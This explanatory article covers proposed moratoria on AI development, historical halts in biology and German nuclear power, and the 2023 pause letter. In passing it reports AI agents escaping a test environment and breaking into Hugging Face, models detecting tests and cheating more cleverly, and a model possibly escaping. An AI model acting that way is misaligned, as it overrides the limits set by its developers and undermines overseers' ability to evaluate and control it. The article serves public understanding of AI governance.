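# Temporary and Indefinite Moratoria on AI Development, and the Worry About Calling for a Stop Too Early

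## What a halt to AI development could mean, and the two disputes about it

A moratorium on AI development is a halt, by agreement or law, to building more capable AI systems. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for six months. It returned with more force in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within a week, the heads of both companies had called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress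 struggles to act*.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about what to do. Some want a halt of fixed length, some want one that lasts until somebody has shown the next systems to be safe, and others want a permanent ban on the most powerful kind of system. Several of the industry's leaders want to slow down but reject any halt.

### Training, and what it has not solved

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its basic capabilities from a vast body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more computing power on each answer. Frontier training means training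 models more capable than any that exist.

The effect of a halt depends on which stages of development it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, although larger pretraining runs still help. A ban on pretraining alone would therefore leave a large source of progress in place.

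Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and the field has no agreed method for it. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told US senators that alignment research is "more like psychology than engineering". He added that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently undergone some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet count on any of the available fixes. Developers also cannot rely on tests to show whether a fix has worked, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at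 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

### How one halt differs from another

A halt to AI development would stop some part of the work on the next models, and it matters which part. Almost nobody in this debate proposes switching off the chatbots people already use. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and their customers would notice no change.

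A halt to pretraining prevents a new base model from being created. UA.News reported that Anthropic chose this option in 2026, when it postponed its next large run, planned for November, by at least six weeks. A halt to release comes later, when the model already exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would let a regulator forbid the release of a model that proves too dangerous. But Rodriguez notes that hackers could steal an unreleased model, or that it might try to escape by itself if it is capable enough.

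A halt can also apply to the use of AI in AI research. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI systems already write almost all the code at the leading companies, and he gave about a 50% chance that they will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Each model would then help build a stronger successor, and people would be less and less able to follow the work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period before a company may use a newly trained model to build more capable ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

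Several bills and campaigns target superintelligence instead, and how much development they would stop depends on how they define it. Kokotajlo uses the word for AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a lower threshold in their bill, whose summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer could go on with frontier training for some time before a ban based on Kokotajlo's definition applied, but lawyers could argue that a ban based on the bill's definition already covers the next generation of models, or even the present one.

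Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A government could cap the computing power that goes into any one model and raise the cap slowly. Rodriguez compares this to rationing a car's fuel, which has the drawback that engineers keep designing more efficient engines. Kokotajlo suggested limiting AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on it, and proposed cutting that share to something like 10%.

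Halts also differ in who has to stop. A single company can halt alone. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until it can build better controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company can halt for roughly as long as its lead over its nearest rival before that rival overtakes it. These leads are short. Amodei has said that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Leads may also become easier to lose. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause sets a company back about a month today, but could set it back several months' worth of research once a rival has thousands of AI researchers working around the clock.

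A government can remove that problem at home by binding every company at once. It can also hold the power to order a halt in reserve. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would let the US commerce secretary suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The question of leads then arises between countries. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause that ultimately rests on a binding international treaty. Some people's support depends entirely on whether other countries also pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to Hunt's *Why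 we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

Most of the argument is about the last difference, which is how the halt ends. A temporary pause has a set end date, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. A conditional moratorium lasts until a stated condition is met. In September 2026, for example, Sanders called for a pause "until a new federal AI regulatory body is up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). A halt may also have neither a date nor a condition. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

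Temporary and indefinite moratoria can be hard to tell apart in practice. In late 2025 a broad coalition demanded a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Those conditions could take decades to meet, so it makes sense to count such a halt as an indefinite moratorium, along with bans that have no exit condition.

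### Does a dated pause help when no solution is in sight?

If a pause begins when nobody knows how to align advanced AI or has a research plan likely to produce an answer before it ends, the companies will most likely resume with the problem still unsolved. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. A six-month pause is much shorter than either estimate.

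The delay from a pause may be shorter than it looks. Chips keep improving during the pause, researchers keep finding better methods, and developers can use the accumulated gains at once when it ends. These gains are usually called an overhang. If the overhang is large, a six-month pause in training would delay dangerous systems by less than six months.

Defenders of a pause answer that it would allow time for more than alignment research. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which says that society may need "the option to buy time" to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.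 Such work can plausibly produce results in months. A company can protect a trained model against theft, and a legislature can set up an inspectorate, even while alignment remains unsolved.

So the dispute is partly about what people expect from the time a pause would provide. Their expectations depend in part on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks it is high will want even a short pause, if researchers use it. Those who think it is close to zero for now have to justify the pause by its benefits for security, law or diplomacy, or else ask for a much longer one.

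Replacing the end date with a condition does not settle when a halt should end. Rodriguez likes the logic of safety checkpoints because the delay lasts exactly as long as needed, but she concedes that checkpoints are only as good as the safety tests, which are not good enough. A halt that ends when a model passes could end because the model detected that it was being tested. Sanders's condition avoids this problem because anyone can observe whether a regulator exists and has rules, but a working regulator does not prove that the next model is safe.

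### Does an early call spend credibility?

The other dispute is about how calling for a halt too early would affect the response to later calls. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the harm it warned of, and the crying-wolf effect is the tendency of false alarms to make people believe later warnings less. The worry is that campaigners will call for a halt over AI systems that turn out to be fairly harmless, opponents will remember it, and people will ignore the same campaigners when they call for a halt over truly dangerous systems.

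Examples of such weariness are easy to find. When Amodei called for new laws on 30 November 2026, the newsletter Tech Trenches responded in *Same Song, New Ticker*, "I have heard this song since 2019." But the effect is hard to isolate, even here. The piece gives at least as much attention to Anthropic's stock-market listing eleven days earlier and to outsiders' inability to verify the pause that the company announced. A reader who distrusts the speaker's motives would discount even a first warning.

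The accuracy of AI warnings is also hard to judge. Many concern systems that do not exist yet, so the harmlessness of today's models does not refute them, although the public may well think it does. And if a halt prevented a catastrophe, the call for it would look just like a false alarm.

The employees' statement shows one way to avoid losing credibility by calling for a stop too early. Its signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI, but not to slow anything yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this distinction because it let people sign who were not convinced that it was time to intervene. The signatories also made no prediction that would prove false if no danger appeared.

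Others think that waiting also carries risks. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident serious enough to alarm people but not to ruin them. Both sides can draw support from Coxon, who wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more viable, as quoted in WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). If events persuade people more than campaigners do, calling for a halt early may do little harm, but it may also achieve little until such an event occurs.

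### Acting too early and acting too late

A choice between two errors underlies both disputes. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues do not take a side or recommend a policy. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) had already described much the same dilemma, and warned that a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades to reach.

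Calling for a halt too early is a different mistake from acting too early. A government that halts training for no good reason loses some of AI's benefits and may be stuck with a bad law. A campaigner whose call fails doesn't change AI development but may still lose some of the public's trust. Of these two mistakes, the evidence dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues state it, covers only acting too early.

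Which of the two errors is worse depends heavily on whether a halt is reversible. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people won't forget about something so valuable. By contrast, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that restarting would be hard, because AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and on a surge of investment that needs momentum. On this view, a pause would scare investors off and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

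If wolajacy is right about investors, a pause with an end date could become indefinite without anyone choosing that. But the argument still assumes that chips will keep improving, and on its own that premise supports a long delay better than a permanent end. Grace's position looks stronger on this point, though she offers a judgement about how societies behave and no evidence from past halts.

### Positions in December 2026

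Amodei wants laws that pace frontier AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states seems to assume a halt without China, and asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume as slowly as the United States can without losing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI,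 wants an international ban on superintelligence that might last for decades. The campaign group ControlAI, for which Miotti speaks, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now. President Donald Trump opposes slowing down. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

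## Three earlier moratoria: recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and German nuclear power

Past moratoria give some evidence on whether people restart something valuable after halting it. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them within a year. The US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014, resumed in 2017 and stopped again in 2025. Germany switched off its oldest nuclear reactors in 2011 for what was meant to be three months and never restarted them. The two halts in biology also began without an agreed way to make the work safe, so they give some evidence on what a pause can achieve when no such method exists.

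### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues made the first such hybrid from bacterial genes and SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. His laboratory had also planned to put SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, warned that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into the human population, and Berg held off. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to join DNA. Scientists began phoning Berg for materials, and he found that many had not thought about the risks at all, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine *Distillations*.

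In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One was to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was to link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories asked only for careful thought before anyone joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and they did not ask for limits on the rest of the field.

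This moratorium had a loose exit condition. The signatories wanted the deferral to last until scientists had attempted to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". They also proposed an international meeting for early 1975. James Watson, a signatory and co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had suggested announcing the meeting, partly to keep the delay short.

When the pause began, nobody had a technical solution or knew whether one was necessary. The signatories wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg later told *Discover* magazine that they "didn't really know if there is any danger". Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists disliked the request, but all of them complied.

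The pause lasted seven months, and in that time scientists learned little about the danger itself. But it led to a meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, attended by about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. For much of the conference the scientists could not agree on which experiments were dangerous or how much risk to accept. Watson, who by then regretted signing the letter, wanted to end the moratorium with or without rules. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which frightened the audience. The organisers drafted recommendations overnight, and nearly everyone accepted them in the morning.

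The recommendations replaced the halt with permission to work under containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind air locks, under negative air pressure, and showering on the way out. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required only the lowest level. Copying DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria required the third level, and the bacteria had to be ones that could barely grow outside the laboratory.

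Those weakened bacteria were the main new idea, and biologists were still building them at the time of the conference. The participants had realised that they could construct strains, and carriers to bring foreign DNA into them, that had little ability to multiply in the wild. They thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". In the meantime, some experiments stayed off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

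The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use a strain of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At the top level, the strain also had to pass a safety test in which it was fed to animals.

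The pause began without a solution and ended with only a partial one. In seven months it produced a scale of risk that most of the field accepted, a promising line of safety research, and a basis for official rules. This is good evidence that a short halt can be worthwhile before anyone has solved the underlying problem. But the biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Hospitals and laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, and biologists could test a weakened strain by counting how many bacteria survived, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

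The argument continued after the pause ended. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium on experiments at Harvard and MIT. It set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, which heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The board advised letting the work proceed under what were in effect the NIH guidelines, and the city agreed. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg, who had called for the pause, spent years lobbying against laws that he thought would ruin the field, and in 1977 he called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous".

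No federal bill passed, and the feared danger did not appear. In early 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his original letter, noting that scientists had published more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. He never published the revision, because the political pressure was already fading. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and a year later it made the guidelines voluntary.

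Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer accepted that those who had seen no risk were right. Researchers had by then run millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Most of those experiments took place after the NIH had dropped the strict rules, so precautions alone don't explain the record. It is fairly strong evidence that the original hazard was small, though it doesn't show that anyone could have known this in 1974.

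Watson drew a harsher lesson from the moratorium, which he had called "a silly emotional response". In his 1999 essay *All for the Good*, he told scientists never to postpone experiments with clear benefits out of fear of dangers that nobody can quantify. He also thought the delay was much longer than seven months. In *Dangers in the lab?*, an oral history recorded in 2008 and 2009, he said that the rules had held back ordinary recombinant work for two years and work on cancer viruses for four. This is a fair point about how to measure the delay a pause causes, because the restrictions that follow can take more time than the pause itself. His general rule is less convincing, because the risks of new technologies have rarely been measured, and the rule would forbid caution when people know least about them.

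The false alarm clearly made Watson less receptive to biologists' later warnings, since he used the episode in the same essay to argue against limits on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. But Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, claimed that the pause had won the public's trust because the warning came from the scientists with the most to lose by stopping. He also noted that people kept asking for another Asilomar whenever a new technology caused alarm. When gene editing became easy, he and Baltimore signed a new statement of concern, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* reported, and in 2019 Berg joined a call for a global moratorium on editing that children would inherit. Scientists and governments took both warnings seriously.

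Berg was not a neutral judge of his own work, and nobody measured public trust in biologists before and after. An anniversary critique reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar eventually "engendered reactive distrust", but it faults scientists for keeping the decisions to themselves, not for warning too early. On balance, the case counts against a strong crying-wolf effect. The signatories had said openly how little they knew, so they had less to explain in 1980 than if they had predicted a plague with certainty. That may have mattered, as may the loosening of the rules as evidence came in.

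### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 and since 2025

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial ones make a virus more dangerous in order to learn how it might become so in nature. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Critics feared that a modified strain would escape from a laboratory, or that somebody would copy the method. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year.

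In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention potentially exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on a federal campus near Washington. After these and other laboratory accidents, the White House announced on 17 October that it would not fund new experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. It set no end date, but funding would resume once the government had adopted a policy for deciding which of these experiments to support.

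Officials and advisers spent the pause working on that policy. A federal advisory board held hearings, the National Academies organised two public symposia, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a risk-benefit analysis of about a thousand pages. Its analysts could compare the risks of different experiments, but there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate absolute risk reliably. The board concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Meanwhile, the NIH exempted roughly half of the twenty or so projects it had first stopped, including some meant to develop mice for testing MERS treatments.

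The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. From then on, a health department committee had to review any proposal likely to create an especially dangerous pathogen before the NIH could fund it. The exit condition worked in that the government met it. Sanders's condition for an AI pause, a functioning regulator with clear rules, is also procedural, but meeting it is a much larger task, so an AI pause might last longer than three years.

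Few people were satisfied afterwards. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned against the experiments, welcomed the review but thought the research had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. Many virologists thought the pause had also halted useful, low-risk work. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects, and in 2023 the government's own advisers recommended that it cover more research. By then, the argument over whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan had made gain-of-function research a partisan issue.

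President Trump halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again on 5 May 2025. His executive order ended it in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States at least until the White House had written a new policy. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing rules, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

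The 2014 pause produced a procedure but did not settle whether the benefits of the most dangerous experiments justify their risks. This left the procedure vulnerable when a pandemic and a change of government revived the question. The same could happen after an AI pause that ends with a new regulator but no agreement on how much risk to accept.

### German nuclear power, 2011–23

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Germany's 17 reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. Few Germans expected a tsunami, but Chancellor Angela Merkel said that such an accident in a rich country with high technical standards changed the situation for Germany as well.

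Within four days Merkel's government had announced a three-month moratorium. It ordered the operators of the seven oldest reactors to shut them down, and an eighth was already off the grid. It also suspended a law that her coalition had passed in late 2010, against fierce opposition, to extend the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Before that extension, a phase-out passed by a centre-left government in 2002 would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s.

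Two commissions reviewed nuclear power during the three months. The Reactor Safety Commission assessed how well the plants could withstand earthquakes, floods, power failures and aircraft crashes. It found them better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though some of the oldest had weak protection against aircraft crashes. An ethics commission of politicians, academics, church leaders and others considered whether the country should use nuclear power at all, and recommended leaving it within a decade. The engineers had found no emergency, so the decision to close the plants rested on a judgement about what risks to accept. Merkel's party also faced electoral pressure to close them. Two weeks into the moratorium, it lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for nearly six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens.

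On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 for a new phase-out. The eight reactors already offline never restarted, and the law gave each of the other nine a closing date, the latest at the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the government kept the last three running until 15 April 2023.

Later judgements of how Germany handled its moratorium and phase-out were mostly unfavourable. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant during the moratorium had been unlawful, partly because the authorities had not consulted its owner. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that coal had replaced much of the lost nuclear power, at a cost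 of about $12 billion a year. Most of that cost came from air pollution, which they estimated killed about 1,100 more people a year. Supporters answer that the phase-out ended the risk of a severe accident and the production of more nuclear waste, and that renewable energy grew quickly. But by the time the last reactors closed, polls showed that most Germans wanted to keep them.

The reversal came too late to matter much. The utilities had been planning for closure for over a decade, had let staff and supply contracts go, and were already dismantling the older plants. This fits wolajacy's worry that an industry needs momentum and might not restart, but that result took a law and many years of preparation, and three months of idleness would not have produced it.

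### Barnett's argument that an AI pause could become indefinite

In a 2023 online debate that followed that year's open letter, Matthew Barnett used the German case to argue against campaigning for a generic AI pause. Barnett was then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he worried that people who asked for one might get a much longer one, which he thought would probably be harmful on balance.

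Barnett distinguished moratoria that end quickly from those that turn into indefinite bans. He put recombinant DNA, the 2014 gain-of-function pause, and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial halt to genetic screening in 2013 in the first group. In the second he put the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty, and the bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes. He gave a probability of 10% to 50% that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market.

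He saw three routes to such an outcome:

- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law from the start, as many have done with human cloning.
- They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did.
- They could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, even though building remains legal. Barnett compared this with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

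The most important route for the 2023 letter and its successors is the extension of a temporary pause, which Barnett thought would happen naturally. If developers had to prove a system safe before resuming, he argued, they would fail, because a capable AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection. He doubted that anyone could meet such a standard in decades. The overhang would also grow during the pause, and a society that feared the jump in capabilities when it ended might prefer to keep waiting. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could also take over the campaign and prolong the ban.

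Barnett thought a longer pause would be worse than a brief one. He agreed that it would give more time for safety research and policy, but expected each extra year to add less while the harms grew. People would wait longer for cures and for the wealth that AI could bring, and the ban would become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. He estimated that the computation needed for human-level AI might one day cost only about $1 million. If an international ban made chips roughly ten times as expensive, three or four halvings in the price of computation would cancel the increase. The price has halved about every two to three years, so this would take about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost of training further. Any country could then break the ban and become enormously rich. Barnett concluded that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global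 police state, whose effects might outlast the ban. In the extreme case, humanity might never build advanced AI.

Barnett conceded that a police state could be the lesser evil if catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the case for catastrophe too abstract. He pointed out that GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed to understand human values fairly well. That part of his argument has held up least well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4 and had also had alignment training. A reader who takes the danger more seriously than he did can accept his whole account of how pauses become permanent and still prefer a long pause.

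The three historical cases only partly support his warning about extension. The announced length of a halt was a poor guide to its actual length. Berg's group set no date and finished in seven months, the flu researchers announced 60 days and took a year, and Germany announced three months and never restarted the reactors it had shut down. But Germany already had a phase-out plan, a large anti-nuclear movement and an opposition that had campaigned for closure for years. The moratorium sped up a decision that much of the country had already made and that Merkel had only just reversed. The German case is therefore weak evidence that a pause without such support would become permanent.

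The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a halt can end without proof of safety. The scientists at Asilomar could not prove that their experiments were safe, but they resumed them under rules that they expected to revise. They ran the process themselves and badly wanted to return to work. Berg thought it also helped that they reached a settlement before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed", and he doubted that the same model would work where economic interests and deep moral disagreements were involved. AI in 2026 involves both. Its developers are at least as eager to resume as the biologists were, but a movement for permanent prohibition already has a bill in Congress. An AI pause could therefore become permanent, as the German nuclear moratorium did, more easily than it could have in 2023.

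Gain-of-function research no longer fits either class. In 2023 Barnett could reasonably list it among the moratoria that end quickly, although its halt had lasted three years, a long time by the standards of AI. But the halt returned in 2025. His nuclear example does not fit neatly either. The Soviet Union broke the test moratorium in 1961 with a large series of explosions, including the biggest ever. The later treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but the parties continued testing underground. Moratoria can collapse, return or shrink to part of the original activity. Nobody can work out how likely each outcome is from a handful of chosen examples, so Barnett's 10% to 50% is a personal judgement.

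If Barnett is right that the temptation to defect is so strong that only a world police state could maintain the ban, then most attempts at an indefinite pause would fail long before they produced such a state. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the debate, replied roughly along these lines. He expected states to abandon the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so campaigning for one would raise the risk of tyranny only slightly. Barnett answered that he was uncertain about feasibility, and that infeasibility is also a reason not to advocate a policy. His answer is reasonable, but it replaces the warning about tyranny with a more ordinary objection, that the campaign would waste effort and lead to a lopsided ban that the most law-abiding countries obey longest.

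David Manheim, a policy researcher who favoured a moratorium, thought Barnett had the wrong kind of halt in mind. He argued that research could continue during a moratorium, and that governments could allow a form of AI again once experts concluded it was safe in a specific situation. He compared this to banning nuclear explosions while letting laboratories study nuclear physics for power plants. He also wanted governments to start early on building the means to stop AI, since he doubted they could do it later. Barnett denied assuming that safety research would stop. He was happy to lock in rules against dangerous systems if anyone knew how to write them, but he used "moratorium" in its usual sense, to mean that nobody builds the technology until the halt ends.

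The historical record largely supports Manheim's account of how halts loosen. Asilomar sorted experiments into levels and allowed most of them to resume at once. The NIH exempted particular virus projects while its pause was in force, and the Food and Drug Administration approved genetic tests a few at a time after its 2013 order. Selective release gives a government an option between keeping a full halt and lifting it all at once. Barnett feared that a government would avoid choosing between those two by waiting.

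Manheim's version is still an indefinite moratorium for the systems that worry people most. He wanted restrictions to continue "forever" on any type of AI that developers could not show fairly rigorously to be safe. Narrow tools, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, might pass quickly. A general system that can recognise when it is being tested might not pass for decades. For such systems, Manheim's proposal would lead to much the same outcome that Barnett predicts. Manheim thinks that outcome is right, while Barnett thinks the world would lose too much by waiting.

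## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### What the signatories asked for

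The request covered only the training of frontier models. Companies could keep selling the models they had, and most AI research could continue. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, and pausing every run above some threshold. Very few companies could attempt such a run.

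The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. They did not say which governments should do this, or under what law.

The signatories proposed two uses for the six months. AI laboratories and independent experts would write and adopt shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. Developers would also help policymakers build the AI governance that governments lacked, including dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and the largest concentrations of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditors, liability rules, and public funding for safety research. The signatories also wanted institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption they expected from AI.

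The six-month pause was supposed to produce protocols and institutions. In this it resembled the recombinant DNA moratorium, which the Future of Life Institute cited as a precedent. The signatories also wanted developers to put more effort into making existing systems safe and aligned, but they did not promise to solve alignment in six months.

However, the standard for the protocols was much higher than any the biologists had set. Any system that followed them had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the institute supported this standard with a milder principle, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A set of protocols might have met the milder standard within a year or two, but meeting the stricter one for a very capable system probably requires solving alignment.

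The end date was also less definite than "six-month pause" suggests, because six months was a minimum. Elsewhere, the letter says that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Readers could therefore sign in support of either a temporary pause or a conditional moratorium. The institute's FAQs describe the request simply as a pause "for 6 months".

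Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public on 29 March. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, had advised the institute's staff on the text. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before the planned date, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign, so the institute had to tighten its checks on signatures.

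### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two computer science students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, while others filled in a form.

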